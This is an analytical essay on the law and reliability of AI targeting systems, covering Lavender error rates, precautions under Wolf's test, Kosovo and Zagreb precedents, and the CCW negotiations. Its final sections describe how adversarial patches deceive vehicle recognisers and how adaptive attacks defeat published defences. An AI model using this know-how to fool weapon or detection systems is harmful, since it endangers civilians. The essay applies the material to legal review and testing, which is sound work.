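Suppose software screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 are fighters. It flags 90% of the fighters (180 people) and 1% of the civilians (98 people). Although it flags only 1% of civilians, they make up 35% of the people on its list, because civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to one. The 10% error reported for Lavender is the share of flagged people who were not militants, so it is comparable to the 35% here rather than the 1%. A reviewer who confused the two measures would badly misjudge the danger.

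In a variation of this example, the software has a known vulnerability because it gives a high score to anyone whose phone once belonged to a fighter. The opponent starts giving such phones to civilians, and the share of civilians flagged rises to 3%, or 294 people.

The army considers a higher threshold, which would reduce the number of fighters flagged to 140 and halve the ordinary errors from 98 to 49. It would not remove the other 196 civilians, because their phones give them high scores. The army could also require a second source, such as direct observation, which confirms 85% of the flagged fighters and wrongly confirms 10% of the flagged civilians. Or it could do without the software and have analysts build each case by hand. In the time available, they can examine only 1,000 people chosen at random. They would find 18 of the 20 fighters in that group and wrongly flag five civilians.

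| Option | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as share of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, weakness not exploited | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| Software, weakness exploited | 180 | 294 | 62% |
| With a higher threshold | 140 | 245 | 64% |
| With a second source | 153 | 29 | 16% |
| Analysts without software | 18 | 5 | 22% |

The higher threshold protects 49 civilians but loses 40 fighters as targets, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it is feasible. It also makes the list slightly worse, since it removes a larger share of the fighters than of the civilians. The second source protects 265 civilians and loses 27 fighters. Somebody also has to check 474 people, but an army would have to value its analysts' time extraordinarily highly to call this infeasible. The result depends on the second source being independent, because a source that used the same phone records would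 confirm many of the same mistakes.

The analysts' method protects 289 more civilians than the unprotected software and loses 162 more fighters. But if the army already has a second source, switching to the analysts protects only 24 more civilians and loses 135 more fighters. Wolf's test might well not require that switch. The test's result depends on which precautions are already in place, so a state could make a good measure look poor by comparing it with the wrong starting point.

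The army may not be allowed to weigh costs if it plans to attack everyone on the unprotected list. More than six in ten people on that list are civilians, so it is probably less accurate than distinction requires. If so, the army would have to improve the system or stop using it for attacks, whatever the cost. Even with the second source, about one in six people on the list is a civilian, and Wolf's test does not establish that the list is then accurate enough.

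### When a flawed system may be better than the alternative

Comparing methods can also favour the software, because a flawed system may still harm fewer civilians than the available alternative. Under Wolf's test, an army that had both methods would have to use the software if it wrongly flagged fewer civilians and brought no greater military disadvantage.

*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) supports the legal half of this argument. Jensen reads Article 57 as requiring a certain analysis but not that a human perform it, and expects that autonomous systems may one day do the analysis as well as people or better. Jensen also cites Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on human decision-makers as a product of history. The ICRC disagrees, as it wants combatants to make these judgements themselves. Jensen's case combines an interpretation of the law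 with a prediction about autonomous systems, and performance data are needed to support that prediction.

One of the Lavender officers, speaking from experience, reported trusting a "statistical mechanism" more than soldiers who had just lost friends. Grief and anger may well distort a soldier's judgement. But the same officer claimed to have added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. There is also no comparable figure for analysts working under the same conditions, so the 90% figure doesn't show whether the software was better or worse than people.

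There is firmer evidence that people make serious identification errors. On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, its pilots bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo and killed about 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees. NATO's explanation, as recorded by the committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), was that the vehicles looked military to the naked eye from 15,000 feet, although they looked like tractors on the cockpit video. A good recogniser working from that video might have prevented the attack, but one trained without examples of Kosovo tractors might have made the same mistake.

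The comparison also depends on what the army would do without the software. According to the Lavender officers, Israel had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes, to keep such strikes proportionate. For a junior fighter at home, the alternative to a strike based on Lavender may therefore have been no strike. A lower error rate does not help civilians if the number of attacks grows faster than the error rate falls. For example, analysts who are wrong about one in ten of 50 targets would endanger five civilians, while software that is wrong about one in 20 of 5,000 targets would endanger 250.

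A commander could reply that fewer strikes may prolong the war and cause more deaths on both sides. That is possible, but the effect is much harder to estimate than an error rate, and an army that relies on this argument should have evidence for it. The comparative argument is most persuasive when the attack will happen anyway. If a unit is about to shell a convoy based on a blurred picture, a recogniser that correctly identifies more of the vehicles is an improvement, even if an opponent can sometimes deceive it.

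### Whether anyone can do the weighing

In the example, the army knew that the opponent was handing out phones, but a reviewer usually has to estimate the probability of such interference beforehand. Suppose engineers could remove the phone weakness by delaying the system for three months. The delay would protect 196 civilians if the opponent exploited the weakness and none if it did not. At a probability of 1% the expected benefit is about two civilians protected, and at 50% it is 98. A reviewer has little basis for choosing between those probabilities, because past trials do not show what an opponent will learn or attempt. The opponent also adapts, and has more reason to look for a weakness if it knows the state has left one open.

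The number of civilians at risk may be just as uncertain. +972 Magazine reported in June 2025 that Israel's army was using an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate to declare neighbourhoods of Gaza empty, and that strikes there had killed hundreds of civilians in recent weeks. If an army relies on software that undercounts the people present, it will undervalue every precaution meant to protect them.

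Precautions that work whether or not the opponent interferes are easier to justify. The second source, for example, would reduce the number of civilians on the list from 98 to about ten even if nobody handed out a phone. A state that cannot estimate the disputed probability of an attack can start with such measures.

Military costs raise a different problem, because the army that would bear them also estimates them. Outsiders rarely see these estimates, and the civilians at risk have no say in them. The ICTY committee thought that human rights lawyers and experienced commanders would probably value military advantage and civilian injury differently, and it proposed the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard. The committee was discussing proportionality, but Wolf's test has the same difficulty.

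Some claims about cost can still be checked for consistency. A Lavender source said it was worth an officer's time to verify senior commanders but not junior fighters. Under Wolf's test, a junior fighter's low value is a reason to check, because the army loses little if he escapes in the meantime. If checking him takes more time than the strike is worth, it makes more sense to leave him alone than to attack him unchecked.

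Commanders who weigh one attack at a time can easily miss errors that repeat across every copy of a system. If two months of retraining would reduce the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle by one in a thousand for each strike, a commander planning one strike would hardly wait for it. Over 20,000 strikes, however, the retraining would save about 20 vehicles, and engineers would need to do it only once. The state therefore has to weigh the retraining when it reviews the weapon, since no single commander will have reason to. The average can also mislead, because an opponent who finds a pattern that triggers the error could cause many of the 20 in one afternoon on the same road.

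The law is less clear about adding up the harm from separate attacks. In a judgment of January 2000, ICTY judges suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together violate the law. The committee read this cautiously, and wrote that a series of attacks that are each lawful does not become a crime merely by accumulation. The reason for considering attacks together is stronger when they share a known software fault.

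### How the prosecutor's committee judged NATO's precautions

The committee's report, which judged feasibility after the event, described the duty to verify as "high but not absolute". Commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means, but they have some discretion over which resources to use. NATO aircraft flew 38,400 sorties and released 23,614 munitions, and about 500 civilians died. The committee did not think these figures indicated a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties.

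For part of the campaign, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences. The committee found nothing inherently unlawful in this, and thought that modern technology had allowed the crews to distinguish targets in the vast majority of cases. It thus gave weight to the crews' safety, much as Wolf does. It accepted that a closer look from a lower altitude could have helped at Djakovica, but did not find the crews or their commanders reckless enough for criminal charges.

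The strike on the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 is harder to excuse. It killed three people and injured about 15. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement office. An intelligence officer had estimated the office's position from its street address, using a land navigation method unsuited to aerial targeting, and mistakenly picked out the embassy. Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015) reproduces the American government's explanation, in which Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering conceded that the databases had the embassy in the wrong place and that nobody who might have known the building was consulted.

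The later checks failed because reviewers compared the target's coordinates with a database that contained the same error. One intelligence officer suspected a mistake, but the warning did not reach senior managers in time. Asking someone who knew the neighbourhood would have taken very little effort and could have saved the people in the embassy, so it was plainly a feasible precaution on Wolf's test.

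The committee nevertheless recommended against an investigation. It held that the aircrew were not to blame for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for another agency's false information. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted the recommendation not to investigate the campaign (Amnesty International, 2000). The committee was applying criminal law, under which the offence requires intention or recklessness and not just simple negligence, so its conclusion does not establish that the United States had taken every feasible precaution. The American government accepted responsibility for the strike and agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the victims' families. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

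The committee also had limited evidence. It relied mainly on public documents and did not speak to the people who directed the bombing, and NATO gave only general answers when the prosecutor's office asked about specific incidents. The committee could hardly have recalculated the disadvantages of flying lower or making another check. Someone investigating the vehicle recogniser would need the test reports, the threshold and the reasons for choosing it, all of which the army would hold.

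A similar error may have caused the American strike that killed more than 120 children at a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, relays a Bloomberg report on an unreleased Pentagon review, which reportedly blamed staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as well as the outdated intelligence. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that the American command for the region has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, though the military has not officially acknowledged responsibility.

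When a military adds checks after a disaster, that is some evidence that they were practicable beforehand. Human Rights Watch drew a similar inference when NATO tightened its rules after Djakovica. The inference is not conclusive, because the law judges commanders on what they knew at the time. But if staffing cuts contributed to the Minab strike, the argument that checking would have taken too many analysts deserves little weight, because the state itself had made the precaution harder to take.

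## The view that systems with unpredictable failures should not be used

According to Wolf, an army may weigh costs only if its attack already satisfies distinction and proportionality. People who hold the strictest view think that an attack using the vehicle recogniser fails this condition, and that the army therefore may not weigh costs at all.

Supporters of this view rely on Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which bans indiscriminate attacks. The ban covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective, as well as attacks with weapons that users cannot direct at one or whose effects they cannot limit. In each case the attack must be "of a nature to strike" military and civilian objects "without distinction". Article 57 requires feasible precautions, but the ban in Article 51(4) does not depend on what is feasible. A state that has tried every practicable way to fix a weapon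 may therefore have met its duty of precaution and still be barred from using it.

The engineers cannot list the patterns that cause the recogniser to misidentify objects, so a commander who launches the drone does not know whether the next vehicle it encounters will have one of those patterns on it. On the strict view, the commander has directed the missile at whatever the software will label as a military objective, rather than at a military objective.

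Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI that helps armies choose targets. It argues that a capability "whose effects cannot be anticipated cannot be limited", and that using one breaks the rules whether or not it harms a civilian. Tests and simulations only partly show how such systems fail, and data from one war may be a poor guide to another. Human Rights Watch also rejects the argument that an army can field a system early and withdraw it if it goes wrong, because by then the army has already attacked people without the information that the law requires. The briefing expressly excludes autonomous weapons, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to a weapon that fires without human approval.

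### The test for an indiscriminate weapon

Soldiers can use almost any weapon indiscriminately, for example by firing a rifle blindly into a crowd. Lawyers call a weapon inherently indiscriminate only if soldiers cannot use it in any other way under normal conditions. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice described forbidden weapons as those "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets".

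The usual examples of weapons that nobody can aim at a specific target come from the Second World War. Germany could aim its V-2 rockets at London but not at anything in particular there, and Japan released balloons that carried bombs across the Pacific on the wind. The usual example of a weapon whose effects nobody can limit is a biological agent, which spreads from person to person once released.

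The recogniser's missile hits the vehicle that the software has chosen, and its blast is small, so it resembles neither kind. Human Rights Watch relies on the words about effects, but this stretches them, because lawyers have mostly applied them to harm that spreads. The words about direction fit better, because a deceived recogniser guides the missile accurately to the wrong object. Even so, the recogniser can attack tanks in an empty desert without endangering anyone else, and a weapon with a normal lawful use is not inherently indiscriminate. The strict view is therefore much more persuasive as a limit on where a state may use the weapon than as a ban on owning it.

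### The rockets fired at Zagreb

The most useful precedent is the case of Milan Martić, president of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia. On 2 and 3 May 1995 his forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring at least 214. The Orkan is unguided, and the version used at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, each of which scattered about 420 steel pellets.

According to the ICTY's trial judgment of June 2007, the Orkan rocket could stray about 1,000 metres in any direction at its maximum range of about 50 kilometres, and its bomblets then fell over about two hectares. The crews fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away. Martić's lawyers argued that the city contained military targets, including the defence ministry. The judges considered this irrelevant because the Orkan could not hit specific targets at that range. They called it an indiscriminate weapon and treated its use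 against a crowded city as evidence that Martić had deliberately attacked civilians. Martić received 35 years in prison for this and other crimes, and the Appeals Chamber upheld the sentence in 2008.

A circle with a radius of 1,000 metres covers about 314 hectares. If a rocket were equally likely to burst over any part of it, the bomblets, which spread over two hectares, would have less than a 1% chance of covering a given building. Rockets tend to land nearer the middle, so the true chance was probably somewhat higher, but nearly all the bomblets would still have missed the target.

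By this measure, the recogniser would be far more discriminating than the Orkan or most artillery if it chose correctly in 98 of 100 strikes. A rare error does not mean that an otherwise accurate weapon strikes "without distinction", and *Martić* gives little support for the claim that it does.

However, gunners could look up the Orkan's scatter in advance and reduce it by firing from closer range. The recogniser's 98% comes from trials in which nobody was trying to deceive it, or in which testers used patterns they already knew. Suppose an opponent finds a new pattern that makes the recogniser mistake a van for a target nine times in ten, and paints it on 30 delivery vans that use one road. A drone that meets all of them would attack about 27. The 98% would still be correct for ordinary vehicles, but the commander could not use it to predict the drone's errors on that road.

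An induced error also differs from scatter because an opponent can concentrate the recogniser's mistakes on one place or one kind of vehicle. Orkan rockets fell at random, so the people of Zagreb shared the risk. Concentrating the mistakes makes the danger worse for the people affected, but it fits the wording of Article 51(4) less well. The article covers attacks that strike military objectives and civilians "without distinction", and a weapon that reliably attacks painted vans does distinguish between targets, though wrongly.

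The judges' reasoning is the part of *Martić* that most supports the strict view. They assessed the Orkan as it was used, fired from that range at a city, and did not ask whether another use of it might have been lawful. A court that applied the same reasoning to the recogniser would ask what its users could expect on a road full of civilian traffic, against an opponent with reason to interfere. If only the recogniser protected the vans, the court could plausibly find the attack indiscriminate, even though using the same drone in the desert would be lawful.

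No court has said how much error is acceptable. In 2011, ICTY trial judges in the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a known military target as evidence of unlawful shelling. The Appeals Chamber rejected that limit the following year because the trial judges had not explained how they chose it. A reviewer who set a maximum misclassification rate would face the same objection unless they had evidence to justify the number.

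### Unpredictability and dignity

Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that people cannot predict what the weapons will do. They also object, on grounds of human dignity, to a machine deciding to kill a person, however accurate it is. Better engineering could in principle answer the first objection, but not the second.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supports a rule against using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited", and a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC sees these two provisions, which are separate from its proposals on human targets, as putting the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

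The ICRC separately wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its reasons in this paper are mostly practical. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces and armed groups to acquire the weapons.

The only objects the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack are those that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A drone designed to attack only armoured vehicles would formally comply with both proposals, but it could still mistake a painted van for an armoured vehicle and attack it. For recogniser errors like this, the ICRC's rule on anticipated effects matters more than its limits on targets.

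In a 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch argued that AI's unpredictability warrants a moratorium on using it as the basis for targeting decisions. It also argued, in a 2025 report on autonomous weapons and human rights, that a machine cannot understand the value of a life and so violates the dignity of anyone it selects to kill.

The British campaign group Article 36 also makes both arguments. In a briefing to the Geneva negotiators, Article 36 (2025) listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability among the core elements of meaningful human control. Its later argument against AI-generated target lists is more about dignity. Guyot and Moyes (2026) object in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* that such systems treat people "en masse as objects to be processed", and argue that individuals should have a right to keep their personal data out of them. These objections would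 apply to Lavender even if it were perfectly accurate.

The dignity claim is less relevant to a system that looks for vehicles, although vehicles usually have people in them. It also has no clear basis in Article 51(4), which concerns whom an attack strikes rather than who decides to attack. Under present law, opponents of using the recogniser therefore have to argue mainly from its unpredictability.

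### Researchers and developers who argue from technical limits

Some AI researchers have opposed autonomous weapons because they doubt the weapons would work well enough. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argued in 2012 that robots lacked the senses to tell civilians from combatants. He added that programmers had no definition of a civilian precise enough to code, and that robots lacked the common sense to judge unfamiliar situations. Missy Cummings, an American engineer and former fighter pilot, called in 2025 for a ban on generative AI in any form of weapon control because it can produce convincing but false output.

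Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries instead that autonomous weapons will work well and leave people defenceless. He wrote in *Nature* in 2015 that the laws of physics would limit these weapons more than any deficiency in their AI. An argument from technical limits can also stop holding as the technology improves. Vision systems have improved enormously since 2012, which weakens Sharkey's point about the senses, but they remain vulnerable to deliberate deception.

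In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough for that purpose. He accepted, however, that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards. The published terms barred the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law or policy requires human control, so the limit depended on the government's rules rather than on a judgement about reliability.

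Anthropic's statement deserves some weight, because the company knew its models well and risked losing a large customer by making it. But the statement concerned general-purpose language models as they were at the time. A small program that only recognises vehicles can fail in fewer ways, and its developers can test it much more thoroughly. The statement also did not rule out decision support, where a deceived model can mislead the officer who relies on it.

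### Three replies to the strict view

Russia's main reply is that existing law is enough. According to a transcript from the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. This partly answers campaigners who want a treaty, because a weapon that nobody can direct is already illegal. But in this reply Russia accepts the strict view's reading of Article 51(4) and disputes only the need to add to the article.

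It also leaves each state to decide, usually in secret, whether its own recogniser falls under the ban. Austria told the same meeting that states needed legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches". The disagreement among lawyers over painted patterns suggests that Austria is right that the law is unclear, whether or not a treaty would clarify it.

Defenders of the recogniser can also point out that all weapons fail sometimes. Shells fall short, guidance fins jam, and bombs hit the wrong building, yet the law does not ban artillery or aircraft. This is a good answer to the claim that a single unpredictable failure makes a weapon unlawful. It is less convincing about induced failures, because every copy of the recogniser shares the same weakness, whereas a jammed fin on one bomb does not make a jam on the next more likely.

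Some reply on humanitarian grounds that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths by keeping more accurate weapons out of use. The United States made this case to the Geneva group in 2018, citing examples such as self-deactivating munitions and software that helps commanders notice civilians. Russia told the 2026 meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. Guyot and Moyes answer that benefits "in hypothetical scenarios" should not outweigh the harm already seen alongside AI-based targeting, which has involved more attacks and little human evaluation.

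Settling this would require figures that compare the recogniser with what soldiers would do without it, and neither side has them. The reply is stronger against a total ban than against a partial one. A state that kept the recogniser out of places where nothing else protects civilians would lose few of the benefits that the United States describes, since a self-deactivating munition does not depend on recognising a van.

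### What the Geneva text requires

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose mines protocol contains the agreed definition of "feasible". From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) shows what the group had provisionally agreed by 18 December that year.

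The draft prohibits the use of inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons in all circumstances. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Article 51(4) mentions only limiting effects, so "anticipated" is the important word for a learned system. If it means that users must foresee each mistake, they could not use the recogniser anywhere. If they need only foresee how much harm the mistakes could do, they could use it in the desert but not on a busy road. The reference to circumstances favours the second reading, which is also consistent with the reasoning in *Martić*.

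To keep a weapon's effects foreseeable, states should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks the weapon may carry out on its own. They should test weapons, including in realistic simulations, and make sure that commanders and operators understand the weapons' limitations. They should also review the weapons' legality, and repeat the review after any modification that significantly affects how the weapons choose targets.

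The December draft does not mention opponents who deceive the system or poison its data. It tells states to reduce bias in data sets and automation bias in people, but a state could comply fully without ever testing its recogniser against a van painted to fool it. Directive 3000.09 is more demanding on this point, although the United States opposes a binding treaty.

The wording on predictability changed between drafts. An earlier version asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that the drafters had deleted this wording. The July 2026 draft restored the four terms and also called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and the ICRC urged states to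 keep both. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation accepts that predictability and explainability matter to many states but warns that the words have separate technical meanings. It suggests that a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That would still demand a lot of the recogniser, because an operator who cannot tell when the software has been deceived has little to base a judgement on.

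The wording on legal review became firmer. In December the draft used "should", and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that Article 36 already makes reviews compulsory for parties to the Protocol. By 4 September 2026 the paragraph on reviews used "must". According to a United Nations transcript of that day, Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, accepted the word on the understanding that it reflects only duties each state already has. Türkiye also said that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

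The text applies only to systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it does not cover software that marks vehicles on an analyst's screen. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on record that day that a weapon fits this description if its users give it a class of targets and it decides which members to attack, as opposed to a particular formation that the users have identified themselves. A drone sent to find any armoured vehicle would therefore be covered, and a painted van is also most likely to deceive a drone used this way.

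EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

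### The November 2026 Review Conference

The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Support for a treaty was broad. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate based on the group's text, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) cites as evidence of support for international controls.

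The disagreement was partly about speed. A cross-regional group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Both would have committed the states to negotiating a protocol, a binding addition to the convention.

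The CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents could block this. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already covers the technology. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reported that before the conference Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group, had also named India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it.

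Early on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and campaigners described the result as the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

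The conference did not change the law that applies to the vehicle recogniser. A state that wants to field it before 2029 will have to apply Article 51(4), or the equivalent customary rule, without an agreed answer to how much its commanders must be able to anticipate. The expert group could provide that answer if it defined "anticipate" and added deliberate deception to the conditions that states must test for. Even if its text were not binding, it would give reviewers a common standard and make it harder for a state to claim that nobody expected an enemy to paint a van to deceive the system.

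## What testing can show when an opponent adapts

All four views depend on an estimate of how the vehicle recogniser will fail. A reviewer who attaches conditions of use needs to know the error rate under each condition. Boothby's duty assumes that the state knows which kinds of interference still work, and Wolf's weighing requires an estimate of how many civilians a precaution would save. Those who hold the strictest view ask whether commanders can anticipate the weapon's effects at all. These estimates come mainly from tests, which measure accidental errors much better than errors an opponent causes on purpose.

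### What a clean trial record supports

Suppose testers show the recogniser 3,000 civilian vehicles and it mistakes none of them for a target. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a rare error may not have come up. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound for this test is therefore about 1 error in 1,000 vehicles.

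If a system completes 3,000 trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 0.1%. A system with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 error-free trials. A single error in the 3,000 would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The bound applies only to the mix of vehicles in the trials. If 30 of the 3,000 were refrigerated lorries, the clean record supports an error rate for those lorries of no more than about 10%. A reviewer whose forces will operate near a food depot needs that figure more than the overall one.

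Trials also have to be independent, and video can make a small test look large because successive frames of the same object mostly repeat the same trial. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) recorded more than 7,000 frames of cars from above, but only three cars carried the printed patterns.

Finally, the trials have to resemble the conditions of use. Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). They scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it located vehicles and named their types. On the seven types they also had camouflaged examples of, it scored 86.6 without camouflage and 56.8 with foliage, netting or other coverings. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken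 from the ground, so the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. The camouflage that caused this drop was ordinary and had not been designed to exploit the software.

### Why the bound fails against an opponent

The 3/n bound applies to the average error rate over the kinds of input that testers sampled, but an opponent can search for the worst input. Suppose that one in a million possible markings makes the recogniser mistake a van for an armoured carrier. Testers who tried 3,000 random markings would have about a 0.3% chance of including one that does. If they saw no errors, they could correctly conclude that random markings rarely cause the mistake, but an opponent who found one that does could paint it on every van.

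If the error rate on ordinary vans is p, and a share q of vans carry a pattern that deceives the system with probability a, the overall error rate is (1 − q)p + qa. With an ordinary error rate of 0.1%, patterns on 2% of vans and a 90% success rate, the overall rate is 1.9%, or 19 times the rate in the trials. Further trials on ordinary vans would make the estimate of p more precise but give no information about q or a. Testers who try to deceive the system can estimate a for the patterns they find, but no trial can measure q, because the opponent decides how many vans carry a pattern.

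Tests that imitate an opponent also give lopsided evidence, because they can prove that a recogniser has a weakness but not that it has none. If testers fail to deceive it, they have shown only that they could not do so with the time, access and skill they had. That skill may become easier to obtain. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which AI agents, working on their own, broke between 13% and 21% of defences in the real code written by the defences' developers. Newer agents will probably do better.

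### Training on altered inputs

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. Developers alter images so that the model gets them wrong, then train it to label them correctly. Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of images the model still labels correctly after a standard set of automated attacks has altered them within a fixed limit.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences, with ordinary models. The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 on the CIFAR sets and 4 on ImageNet, so the altered pictures look much the same to a person.

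| Test set | Most robust model, altered images | Same model, ordinary images | Best ordinary model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The most robust ImageNet model still fails on more than a third of the altered images. It also makes more than twice as many errors on unaltered images as the best ordinary model. Part of that difference comes from the models' designs. On unaltered ImageNet images, the robust models are on average about 18 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design.

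The loss of ordinary accuracy matters for civilians because a state that chooses the more robust model accepts more mistakes whenever nobody interferes. If the best ordinary ImageNet model failed on every altered image, the robust model would make fewer errors overall only when opponents altered more than about one image in six, based on the figures in the table. A real recogniser would have a different break-even point, and errors among 1,000 everyday classes are not errors about who is a civilian. But the calculation shows why a reviewer needs both accuracy figures, and why Boothby's duty to protect a system against interference does not automatically favour the most robust model.

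The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. The robust accuracies are also best regarded as upper limits, because a stronger attack can only lower them. The leaderboard's standard attacks were first run on more than 50 defended models. For all but one, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

Protection against one kind of change may not extend to another. In Talluri's tests of leading models, robustness averaged over several kinds of change was 23.5 points higher than robustness against the worst kind. Stein and colleagues found something similar when they added AI-generated pictures of camouflaged vehicles to the training data. The overall score on real camouflage rose from 56.8 to 69.9, and the score on foliage rose by 20 points. The score on multi-spectral camouflage, which the image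 generator drew poorly, fell from 75.4 to 70.9, although results also varied by a few points between training runs. That score rose above its original level only after the researchers adapted the generator using 14 real examples.

### Defences that failed once attackers knew about them

Another approach is to detect the interference with separate software, which searches the image for a suspicious region and either covers it before the recogniser processes the image or raises an alarm. In an adaptive evaluation, testers know how the defence works and design their attack to get around it. An enemy may also learn how the defence works by capturing a drone or watching what the drones attack.

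Many defences have failed this kind of test. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods, Athalye and colleagues later broke seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 they examined from 2018 to 2020. It concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

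Some of these defences had only made the tests less effective. Standard attacks calculate which small changes would most affect the model's answer. A defence can obscure that information without making the model any harder to mislead, so the attack fails and the model appears robust. Talluri reports that this happened with a popular method that uses an image generator to clean pictures before classification. Its measured robustness fell sharply when researchers correctly calculated the effect of the cleaning step and repeated the test enough times to allow for that step's randomness.

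More recent studies have tested defences for detectors that find people. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 types of patch. Without a defence, the detectors averaged about 31 out of 100 on attacked images, and the best defence raised this to about 77. Attacks designed to beat the defences got past many of them. One defence that held up well took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving drone. In physical trials, it also tended to mistake people for patches and cover them up.

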